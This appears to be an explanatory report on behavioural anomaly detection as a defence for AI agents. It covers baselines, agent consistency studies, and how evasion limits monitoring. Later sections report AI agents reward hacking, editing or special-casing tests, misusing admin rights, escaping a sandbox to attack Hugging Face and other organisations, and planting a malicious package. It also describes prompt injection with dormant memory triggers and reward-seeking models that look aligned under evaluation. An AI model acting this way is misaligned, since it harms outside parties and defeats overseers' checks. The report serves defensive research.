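# Behavioural analysis as a defence for AI agents: what predictability gives the defender and how evasion limits it

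## What is behavioural analysis, and why is it applied to AI agents?

Behavioural analysis is a computer security technique in which software learns what an account, machine or program normally does and raises an alert when it does something else. Practitioners call the description of normal behaviour a baseline, and a departure from it beyond a set threshold an anomaly. Researchers developed the technique in the 1980s and 1990s for people and conventional programs. Since 2025, security vendors have also offered it for AI agents, in which a language model runs in a loop with tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by sending an email, querying a database or scheduling a payment.

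Behavioural analysis belongs to the wider field of intrusion detection. Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of incidents, which are violations of security policy or imminent threats of violation. Radack's examples include worms and outside attackers, but also authorised users who misuse their privileges, and even a user who mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong system.

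### Known attacks and departures from normal

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) gives the standard definitions of the two classic ways to detect an intrusion. Misuse detection looks for the known patterns of past attacks. Practitioners call such a pattern a signature, which InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* describes as a set of conditions that indicate an intrusion when events meet them. Anomaly detection assumes that nobody knows an attack's form in advance, but that the attack will make the system behave differently from usual.

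A signature cannot match an attack that nobody has yet described. An anomaly detector can catch a new attack because it flags unusual behaviour, but it also flags harmless changes, such as an employee moving to another department. It misses attacks that leave the recorded behaviour unchanged. Many systems therefore combine the two methods.

Denning (1987) set out an early general model of anomaly detection. Its hypothesis is that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use in a system's audit records, the logs of who did what. The model's profiles describe statistically how subjects (such as users) behave towards objects (such as files), and its rules update the profiles from the audit records and detect anomalous behaviour. A profile might record how many files a clerk usually opens in a day and how much that number varies. The model is not tied to any particular system, weakness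 or type of attack, which is a large part of its appeal. But because it depends on the hypothesis about abnormal use, it cannot detect an attacker who does harm while the audit records look ordinary.

### From profiles of people to profiles of programs

Most early work on anomaly detection profiled users, and the profiles had to adapt slowly as people changed their habits. In 1996, Forrest and colleagues instead profiled Unix programs that run with full administrative rights. These programs can do more damage than an ordinary user's programs, and they have, in the paper's words, a "limited range of behavior", which stays fairly stable over time. Forrest and colleagues treated programs as more regular than people because the code of most programs does not change, and a program makes its requests to the operating system (its system calls) at fixed places in that code.

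Suppose that a normal run makes the calls *open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close*. The software pairs each call with the calls one, two and three places later, and records these pairs and their spacing in a database. It then counts the pairs in a new run that the database lacks. If the new run differs only in its fourth call, which is *open* instead of *mmap*, four pairs fail to match. A sequence of length *L* with a lookahead of *k* places contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs, which comes to 18 here, so the mismatch rate is 4 in 18, or 22%.

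The main test case was sendmail, a program that delivers email. Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as they could, and these produced more than 1.5 million system calls. The baseline had only about 1,500 entries, and new patterns almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. The baseline was also specific to sendmail. With a window of six calls, other common programs mismatched it at rates of roughly 5% to 32%.

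Attacks were harder to distinguish from normal runs than other programs were. With a window of eleven calls, two of the four successful attacks gave mismatch rates between 1.7% and 5.3%, another gave 2.2%, and the last only 0.3%. Forrest and colleagues also traced a harmless fault, in which two accounts forward mail to each other in an endless loop. Its mismatch rate was 2.3%, higher than two of the successful attacks, so any threshold low enough to catch every attack would also have flagged the loop. These were preliminary results from artificial messages. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) later collected normal behaviour from live use too.

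Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that their method will not detect an attack that leaves the privileged program making its normal calls. It is also unlikely to detect an intruder who logs in to another person's account, though they thought user profiles might help with that.

### User and entity behaviour analytics

The commercial products that came later are mainly meant to catch intruders who use somebody else's password. The research firm Gartner gave these products their present name, user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), in 2015. According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, earlier products tracked only users' behaviour, and the word "entity" extended the name to cover servers, routers and other connected devices. ObserveIT's *Insider Threat Identified as a Use Case for Behavior Analytics* dates Gartner's market guide to 22 September 2015. The guide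 advised buyers to favour products that profile users together with their peer groups and devices, according to an extract published by the vendor Varonis (2015).

Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* describes software that gathers logs from across an organisation, such as sign-ins, locations and access to data. The software builds a baseline for each user and entity and updates it as new data arrive. When activity departs from the baseline, such as an unusually large data transfer, the software alerts the security team's analysts, who decide whether to investigate. Microsoft cautions that an anomaly is not necessarily malicious or even suspicious, as the sendmail experiment had already illustrated.

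UEBA products also score anomalies by risk. In IBM's example, several failed logins in a short time get a low score, while a user who plugs in multiple USB drives and downloads data in an abnormal pattern gets a higher one. The products are mainly designed to catch malicious insiders, who abuse access the organisation granted them, and compromised insiders, who are outsiders using stolen credentials. Both pass a password check, so their behaviour may be the only thing that gives them away.

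Vendors now make the same argument about agents. In *Bringing agents into the picture*, Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, observes that organisations give agents their permissions deliberately, so permissions alone offer little help in judging whether an action makes sense. An agent that suddenly retrieves far more data than usual, or calls tools it rarely uses, may deserve a look even if each action is permitted. Hunt has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound within its limits. A competitor, Exabeam, claims to have been the first to apply UEBA to agents, in September 2025 (*Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage*, Help Net Security, 2026). *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that agents lead security teams' investment plans for behavioural tools, but that many of those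 teams still struggle to establish what normal activity is for an agent.

### How an agent works, and what record it leaves

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software, which equips the model with tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The scaffolding, also called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and permissions.

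The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness executes the call and sends the result back to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished. The trace is the ordered record of the tool calls and their results in one run.

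Suppose an agent handles invoices for a company. It is instructed to check each invoice against the purchase order, schedule payment if the two match and the amount is below €5,000, and pass everything else to a member of staff. An invoice for €1,250 arrives from an office furniture supplier. The agent calls a tool to read the email and its attachment. It looks up the purchase order, which also gives €1,250, and then the supplier's record, where the bank account matches the one on the invoice. It schedules the payment, writes an entry in the accounts, and reports that it has finished. The trace contains five tool calls, each with its arguments and result.

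After several thousand invoices, the traces will show which tools the agent uses, in what order, for which suppliers and for what sums. A monitor can turn that history into a baseline, using anything from simple counts to trained models. This makes the agent somewhat like sendmail, but a large difference is that no code fixes the order of the five calls. The model chose each one based on what it had just read.

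### What the monitor may have to find

Things can go wrong with the invoice agent in at least four ways.

An agent is compromised when an attacker steers it. One way to do this is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, an attachment might contain a line telling the agent to replace a supplier's bank details. NIST groups prompt injection with data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, and puts models with intentionally placed backdoors in a separate group.

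A dishonest user can misuse a sound agent. For example, a clerk authorised to use an agent might ask it, through the proper channel, to pay invoices from a company the clerk secretly owns. Nobody has tampered with anything. The clerk is still a malicious insider, but one who acts through an agent. NIST's notice explicitly excludes one form of such misuse, the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

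An agent may take a misaligned action, meaning a harmful or unauthorised action in pursuit of its task, even when there is no attacker and the user is honest. For example, an agent processing an invoice that has no purchase order might create a matching one and then pay the invoice. NIST recognises this risk in uncompromised models and gives the example of specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of its objective but defeats its purpose.

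Finally, there is plain malfunction. For example, the order database stops responding and the agent repeats the same query three hundred times. Forrest's mail loop and Radack's mistyped address were both faults of this kind.

The remedy depends on which of these has occurred. If an agent was compromised, the security team has to find the poisoned document and any other agents that have read it. If the agent was misused, the team has to find the person responsible. A misaligned action requires the company to examine the agent's instructions, its permissions or the model's training, while a malfunction requires an engineer to fix the fault. The traces also differ. Three hundred identical queries from a malfunctioning agent stand out from any baseline, but the clerk's fraudulent invoice may produce the same five tool calls as an honest one. Good results on malfunctions are therefore not evidence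 of good results on fraud.

### How to count a detector's errors

A detector can raise an alert on legitimate activity (a false positive) or miss malicious activity (a false negative). Three measures describe how often these errors occur. Suppose the invoice agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 20 are harmful, and the detector flags 65 runs, of which 16 are harmful.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
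|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of harmless runs that the detector flags | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| Recall | Share of harmful runs that the detector flags | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Precision | Share of flagged runs that are in fact harmful | 16 of 65 (about 25%) |

The detector catches most harmful runs and flags few harmless ones, but three in four alerts are false because harmful runs are rare. These rates also depend on the setting. NIST (2003) defines the false alarm measure for a given environment and time frame, so a rate measured on one company's agents may not hold for another's.

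### The claim about agents

The case for watching agents in this way rests on the idea that their behaviour is partly predictable. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) states that agents operate according to programmed objectives and constraints, which makes their behaviour "more predictable in some respects while also enabling more sophisticated evasion techniques". Evasion here means harmful behaviour that an attacker, or the agent itself, shapes so that the monitor does not flag it. If an agent's normal behaviour is narrow, a departure from it is easy to see. But an attacker or agent that can work out what the monitor expects, and act accordingly, may be able to do harm within those limits.

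Huang and colleagues assert this in a literature review, without measuring it or citing a source for it. The one study cited alongside the claim concerns Argos, a system that uses language models to write rules for detecting anomalies in time series, so its agents do the monitoring and are not the ones monitored. The rest of the paper proposes a security architecture. Its formulas include a probability of evasion but assign it no value, and the only evasion figure in the paper, below 5%, is a target for tests. The paper reports 98.3% accuracy in anomaly detection for one component but doesn't describe the data. Even with that description, accuracy would be hard to interpret, because in the example above a detector that never raised an alert would be right about 98% of the runs.

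It is also unclear how far the word "programmed" applies to an agent. Forrest and colleagues could explain sendmail's regularity by its fixed code. An agent's harness is fixed code too, but its objective is usually written in ordinary prose, and a model decides how to act on it. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an Exabeam executive comes close to arguing that people are the more predictable ones, since they have habits and agents don't work set hours. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the order of a mail program's system calls, the hours a clerk works and the tools an agent picks for a task are different quantities. An agent could be steadier than a person in one of them and more erratic in another.

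## In what respects is an agent more predictable than a person?

An agent usually has one job, a fixed list of tools and instructions written for that job. Its behaviour doesn't change because of moods, holidays or a move to another department, as a person's can. Two members of Salesforce's security team made part of this argument in a March 2026 conference talk on how the company monitors the agents that customers build on its platform. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, an online summary of the talk, they consider an agent's logic more constrained and predictable than human behaviour, and say this is why baselines built for each agent give them fewer false alarms. A companion page, *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, says agents are more predictable because developers typically build each agent's logic for a single deployment. The speakers also stressed that no two of these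 agents behave alike, though each can still be regular in its own way. Salesforce sells the platform, so it has an interest in presenting agents as easy to supervise.

Companies that sell behavioural analytics tend to argue that agents are less predictable than people. The Exabeam executive in TechRadar says that people keep regular hours, connect from familiar places and use a stable set of applications, whereas a single ordinary agent workflow may contact dozens of services within seconds. Splunk's *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* states that agents "are not applications issuing predictable requests" and compares them to insiders. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics* states that many agents run for only one operation and stop before anyone can build a baseline for them. These vendors benefit if customers conclude that agents need new monitoring products. Neither the TechRadar article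 nor the summary of the Salesforce talk contains measurements of how regular agents or people are.

Working hours are a poor test of an agent. The invoice agent starts when an invoice arrives, so its timetable depends on the suppliers. Researchers can give an agent the same request several times to measure how consistently it behaves once it has started.

### How closely an agent repeats itself

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six language models the same 19 office tasks, ten times each, and compared the resulting 1,140 traces. Four of the models were from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each), and the others were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had ten tools for handling contacts, calendars, email, a product inventory, weather, arithmetic and notes. Yagubyan simulated the tools so that the same call always returned the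 same result, so any difference between runs came from the model. The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 1.0, the default at most providers.

Yagubyan scored the traces in two ways. Tool sequence similarity (TSS) compares which tools two runs called and in what order, and ignores the arguments. If *s* and *s′* are the two sequences of tool names, then

TSS = 1 − EditDist(*s*, *s′*) / max(|*s*|, |*s′*|)

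The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and |*s*| is the number of calls in *s*. Identical sequences score 1. Ten runs of a task give 45 pairs, and the task's score is the average of the pairs' scores.

Argument consistency (AC) compares what the two runs put into their calls, step by step. If *f* and *f′* are the sets of argument names and values in the two calls at a given step, then the score for that step is

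|*f* ∩ *f′*| / |*f* ∪ *f′*|

This is the number of name-value pairs that the two calls share, divided by the number of distinct pairs across the two calls. AC is the average of this ratio over every step that both runs reach and over all pairs of runs.

One of the 19 tasks was to find an email from Acme Corp, look up Dave's contact details and schedule a one-hour meeting on 4 March at 3 p.m. Two invented runs of it might look like this:

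| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Shared / all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search emails: query "Acme Corp" | Search emails: query "Acme" | 0/2 = 0 |
| 2 | Get contact: name "Dave" | Get contact: name "Dave" | 1/1 = 1 |
| 3 | Create event: title "Meeting with Dave", date 4 March, start 15:00, length 60 minutes | Create event: title "Acme meeting", date 4 March, start 15:00, length 60 minutes | 3/5 = 0.6 |

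Both runs call the same three tools in the same order, so TSS is 1. AC is (0 + 1 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.53, although the two meetings differ only in their titles.

A missing call lowers both scores. Suppose a third run makes the same search as run 1, skips the contact lookup and creates the same event. One deletion turns run 1's sequence into this one, so TSS is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. For AC, the searches match and score 1, but step 2 compares run 1's contact lookup with the third run's calendar event and scores 0. AC is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, even though both runs created the same event.

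Across all models and tasks, the mean TSS was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90) and the mean AC was 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74). Llama was the outlier in the order of its tools, with a TSS of 0.71, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92. Differences between models in AC were not statistically significant. The wording of the task mattered more:

| Type of task | TSS | AC |
|---|---|---|
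| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Several tools in a chain | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Data retrieval | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Computation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The ambiguous requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", were ones an agent can reasonably handle in several ways. Their AC was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks combined. This at least partly supports the argument from narrow purpose, because an agent has fewer reasonable ways to carry out a precise request.

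The final written answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. Differently worded answers can still reach the same conclusion, but because the wording varies this much, a monitor can't treat unfamiliar wording as a sign of trouble.

The difference between 0.87 and 0.69 probably overstates how much the arguments vary. As the third run showed, AC counts some differences in tool order as differences in arguments, which Yagubyan acknowledges. AC also treats "Alice" and "alice" as different values, even though the contact lookup ignores case.

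Yagubyan also scored every run for success. Combinations of task and model with a TSS of at least 0.90 succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others, while AC had no significant relationship with success. Yagubyan therefore calls variation in arguments benign. That is fair when no attacker is present, but an invoice agent's arguments include the sum and the bank account, and a change in either can do harm without changing the sequence of tools. Yagubyan also suggests flagging single runs that depart from a reference sequence, because they are supposedly more likely to fail. The success figures compare whole groups of runs, so they don't establish this for any one run.

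Yagubyan also recommends that a monitor compare only the first two tool calls with a reference run, because 60% of divergences began there. The tasks were too short to support this. Easy tasks took about two calls on average and hard ones about three, so the first two calls made up most of a typical run. An agent that makes fifty calls has far more opportunity to diverge after the second.

The main result has other limits. Real tools return changing results, which Yagubyan expects may make agents less consistent than they were in the experiment. There were only three or four tasks of each type, and newer models have superseded all six that Yagubyan tested. On the other hand, the models had only a short, general instruction to act as a helpful assistant, and detailed instructions for one job might have made them more consistent.

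Yagubyan repeated identical requests, which is the largest difference from real monitoring. The invoice agent receives a different invoice each time. Some have no purchase order and others exceed €5,000, so its traces should differ too. Repeated runs of the same request measure only the variation that the model adds to these differences between invoices.

### When the same agent takes different paths

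Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran a larger test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The first three models are newer than Yagubyan's, and Llama is older. Each model answered 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from more than one passage. The agent had only three actions: search for titles, retrieve a text, or finish with an answer.

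Across ten runs with identical inputs, the average number of distinct action sequences still ranged from 2.3 for Claude to 4.2 for Llama. The models in Yagubyan's study averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences. Counting distinct sequences makes agents look more erratic than TSS does, because a single extra search creates a new sequence no matter how similar the rest of the run is.

Models were less accurate on questions where they behaved less consistently. When a model produced at most two sequences for a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 65% when it produced four or more. This is partly because hard questions cause both more searching and more mistakes. After Mehta allowed for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy remained substantial for Gemini (−0.49), was weak for GPT-5 and Llama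 (−0.16 each) and disappeared for Claude (0.01). Mehta attributes Claude's result to how often it was both consistent and right, which left little variation to measure.

Inconsistency can therefore be a useful warning of failure, and Mehta tested it as one. With the best consistency measure for each model, a randomly chosen failure looked less consistent than a randomly chosen success with a probability of 0.62 to 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. Accepting an answer only if three runs agreed on it raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the four models, but left between 38% and 46% of the questions unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini, gained almost nothing. This method suits a search agent, because repeating a search changes nothing, but it doesn't suit an agent that pays invoices, because each run would pay the supplier again.

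Models were also sometimes consistently wrong. On the hardest questions, a model kept to one or two sequences in 61 cases, and its majority answer was scored as wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 answers were right in substance but worded differently from the reference answer. The rest were real errors that the model repeated consistently. A defender who builds a baseline from such runs will record the error as normal behaviour.

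Mehta's results also count against monitoring only the start of a run. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, but Claude's and GPT-5's had diverged on only 4% to 6%. Agreement at the second step was little better than chance at predicting whether the majority answer was right, with scores between 0.49 and 0.60.

Some of the variation depends on settings that the agent's operator controls. In a small test with 20 questions and five runs of each, Claude and Gemini followed a single sequence per question when Mehta set the temperature to zero, whereas Llama still averaged 2.3 sequences. Accuracy barely changed. In the main experiment, Gemini at first repeated itself in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, and began to vary only after Mehta adjusted a second setting for randomness. So two companies could run the same model and one's agent could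 be much steadier than the other's.

Mehta then gave the models 50 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, with free use of a command line instead of the three actions, and ran each task five times. The number of steps varied much more between runs of the same task. Its standard deviation was 18% of the mean for Claude and 69% for Llama, compared with 8% and 22% on the questions. The average number of steps ranged from about 10 for GPT-5 to 82 for Gemini. The tasks were longer and harder as well as less restricted, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools. It does suggest that predictability is a safer assumption for an agent with a few fixed tools than for one with a command line.

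### Habits that come from the harness

Agents that operate a web browser for their users are regular in a different way. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. They ran seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, 1,000 times each across the three tasks. They also asked 56 students to perform each task three times. The site recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The researchers derived 50 measures from these records and used them to train a classifier to identify whether a visitor was a person or an agent, and which agent it was.

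The classifier made almost no mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.999 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1). Using only technical details of the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts, gave a score of about 0.82, because those details were sometimes identical for three of the agents.

Every agent's mouse pointer jumped straight to the place where the agent clicked, whereas people move the pointer continuously across the page. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields directly, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keys. The students typed much more slowly, and the intervals between their keystrokes varied more than any agent's. Scrolling was a partial exception, since three agents varied in how far they scrolled at least as much as the students did.

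Like sendmail's regularity, some of these habits come from fixed code. The researchers could trace them to the harness for the two open-source agents, Skyvern and Browser Use. Skyvern's code enters most of a long text directly and types only the last 20 characters, 10 milliseconds apart. Browser Use's code clears each text field before filling it, which roughly doubles the number of recorded changes on a page with many fields.

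These habits are less stable than the score of 0.999 suggests. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, because the tasks involved different kinds of interaction. Adding the browser details raised it back above 0.93. The classifier also covered only these seven agents. Changing the instructions could also change a habit. The forum task's instructions were to type rather than paste, and only Claude switched from filling in fields directly to pressing keys.

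The study is strong evidence that agents have recognisable habits, but those habits identify the product, not the purpose of its visit. The same harness carries out the clicks whether the agent is booking its user's flight or following instructions an attacker placed on the page. A defender could use the method to detect an agent that has taken over a person's account, but it would help much less when the agent is authorised to use the account.

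### How regular people are

The best-known data on human regularity come from experiments on masqueraders, people who use somebody else's account. In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) recorded the first 15,000 commands of each of about 70 users of a Unix system. They chose 50 users as victims and inserted stretches of commands from the other 20 into the victims' records. Six detection methods each built a profile from a victim's first 5,000 commands and tested the remaining 10,000 against it in blocks of 100.

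The methods caught between 34% and 69% of the inserted blocks and raised false alarms on between 1.4% and 6.7% of the genuine ones. In *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, Maxion and Townsend (2002) improved on this with a simpler method based only on how often each command appeared. It caught 61.5% of the inserted blocks, with false alarms on 1.3% of the genuine ones, but Maxion and Townsend still judged it unfit for practical use.

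Schonlau and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by using ordinary users doing ordinary work as masqueraders, so their results do not show that people are erratic. For privacy reasons they recorded the names of commands but not the arguments, so opening a payroll file looked the same as opening a shopping list. A missed masquerader may therefore mean only that two users had similar jobs. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* describes a later experiment that modelled how people search, using newly collected data on normal users and masqueraders. It reports detecting every masquerader with a false positive rate of 1.4%. The two datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that detection depends heavily on which behaviour is modelled.

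Maxion and Townsend ran a second experiment to find the causes of the errors, testing every user as a masquerader against every other. Most false alarms arose because people's habits changed after the detector had built their profiles. Four of the 50 users accounted for 60% of these alarms, so most of the others kept fairly close to their earlier habits. The easiest users to impersonate were those whose mix of commands was close to the group's average. Regularity alone would not have protected them, because a profile helps a defender only if other people's behaviour doesn't fit it.

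User 30's was the one account that nobody could imitate. The detector caught all 2,450 blocks that the other 49 users contributed as masqueraders. User 30's record contained only five different commands, and three of them made up 99.6% of the training data. Two of those three, *rshd* and *rdistd*, are background programs that handle remote commands and copy files between machines, so the record of the most predictable user in the experiment came largely from software.

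Software had also shaped the other records. Command sequences shared by at least ten users made up 34.8% of the training data, and Maxion and Townsend suspect that scripts built into the system produced many of them. These shared sequences made different people look alike, so masqueraders were harder to detect. Agents may present a similar difficulty if many run on the same model and harness.

### Comparing agents and people directly

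None of these masquerade figures can be compared with TSS or AC. Schonlau and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell one user from another over days or months of varied work, whereas Yagubyan tested whether an agent would handle the same request the same way ten times. A person who writes the same report every Friday might score well on Yagubyan's test and still be easy to impersonate.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 workers with four agent frameworks on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. People relied heavily on what they could see on the screen, while agents wrote code even for design. This difference in method doesn't show that either group is more consistent. Wang and colleagues did compare variation on the same tasks, but in keystrokes and scrolling, not in the order of larger steps such as looking up a record or sending a message.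 The security company Akamai found that agents' visits to web pages tend to be sparse and direct, with pauses of two to three seconds, and that its model mistook some people for agents because they opened a page, clicked one link and left.

No published study appears to have had people and agents repeat the same office tasks and compared how much their choice and order of steps varied. Without such a study, the general claim that agents are more predictable than people remains a reasonable guess. Narrower evidence suggests that agents type and click more predictably than people. It is plausible that people keep steadier hours than agents, but the support for this in this report comes from vendors' experience.

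For the defender of a particular agent, comparing the layers of its behaviour with each other is more useful than comparing the agent with a person. The choice and order of tools are fairly regular when the request is clear and the tools are few, so a baseline can set narrow limits on them. Tool arguments vary even when the request stays the same, and must vary when it changes, so their limits must be wider or depend on the task. Exact wording varies too much to serve as a baseline.

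## Does knowing an agent's objective tell a defender what it will do?

The invoice agent's instructions give only a goal and some limits, and leave the steps to the model. Huang and colleagues call an agent's objectives "programmed", but that word better fits a payroll program, where anyone who has the code can work out what it will do with a given input. Some of the agent's limits can also be written in code. For example, the harness can refuse any payment of €5,000 or more, whatever the model requests. If a limit appears only in the instructions, the model usually follows it but can still break it.

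To predict the agent's behaviour from its objective, a defender has to assume that the model is pursuing the objective in its instructions, that there are only a few sensible ways to achieve it, that those ways will be available when the agent tries them, and that nobody changes the objective during the run. For most invoices all four assumptions hold and the agent makes its usual five calls, but any of the assumptions can fail.

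### What training teaches a model to pursue

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to a high score more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task as its designers intended.

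In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, describes several cases, including one from training in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could only send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs, until it found a weakness that gave it access to the original. It copied the library and earned the reward, so the training reinforced the copying.

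After enough training of this kind, a model's learned objective may differ from the stated one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for one such difference, called reward-seeking, in which the model forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that has learned to skip every difficult test is hacking its reward, even if it never considers the grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score highly.

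The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a compact style of Python code called a list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = (share of comprehensions in the first copy's code) − (share in the second copy's code)

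If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed near zero. In a separate test, the agent could finish its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version's honesty depended much more on what the documents had said about the grader than the early version's did. As a check, the researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to hack its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified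 model. Safety training might reduce the gap in a released product, so the o3 results are better evidence that this kind of training tends to widen the gap than of how large the problem is in use.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one can look identical while a grader is evaluating them. A baseline built from such runs would fit both models, so a defender couldn't use it to tell them apart. Their behaviour would differ only when the grader was absent or easy to fool.

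### Many ways to the same result

Knowing that an agent wants a passing score does not tell a defender how it will get one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two sets of coding tasks to contradict the written specification, then told agents to follow the specification. An agent could pass only by disobeying that instruction. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on real software repairs.

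The agents passed the tests in four main ways. They edited the tests, wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer, changed how the program compares two values, or wrote code that kept a count so that it could give a different answer the second time it received the same input. On one version of the repair tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both used all four methods, each in more than 14% of cases. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. A defender could therefore have guessed the method fairly well for Claude but poorly for GPT-5, although the objective was the same.

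### Blocked routes

Agents are hardest to predict when the expected way of doing a task doesn't work. In another of OpenAI's training examples, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular date, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had full administrative rights over the computer, and used them to change the time. It received a reward for this too. A defender who read the instruction would have expected the agent to use only the website. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over part of a training run behind the model that did most of the damage in July.

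Something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where staff had accidentally made a hacking exercise unsolvable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that a model attempting the exercise wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to continue. It tried to get money for a phone number so it could register one, then found a free email service, and eventually uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic found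 no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise. Some tried to stop, and one broke off its attack when it realised that its surroundings were real. While the attacks lasted, a monitor that checked only whether the agent was pursuing its assigned objective would not have flagged them.

Anthropic had not anticipated this behaviour in its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved harmfully in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation.

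An agent's mistakes also affect the route it takes. In the July incident, the instructions told each agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The independent evaluator METR found that many agents had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some worked out within hours how to produce the expected answer to any task. Submitting that answer would have been enough to pass, but the agents had read the paper describing the test and wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. To forecast the attack, a defender would have needed to know the instructions, the agents' real aim and their mistake about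 the scoring.

### Objectives that an attacker supplies

Prompt injection also breaks the link between objective and behaviour, because it makes the agent pursue a goal that its owner never set. Knowing the original objective can still help the defender. If an agent whose job is to match invoices to orders changes a supplier's bank details, the change may stand out because it isn't part of that job. The objective helps much less if the attacker wants something that the agent does every day, such as making a payment.

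The injected instruction doesn't have to take effect immediately. Huang and colleagues describe attacks that plant an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, where it stays inactive until a trigger occurs. They define the trigger as a function of the agent's memory, its surroundings and the time, with a value of 0 or 1. For example, a note in the invoice agent's memory might apply only to invoices that arrive after a certain date. While the value is 0, the agent pursues its proper objective and its traces are normal. A defender could watch the agent for months, build an accurate baseline and still have no warning of what it will do when the value changes to 1.

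### What made agents leave their bounds in July

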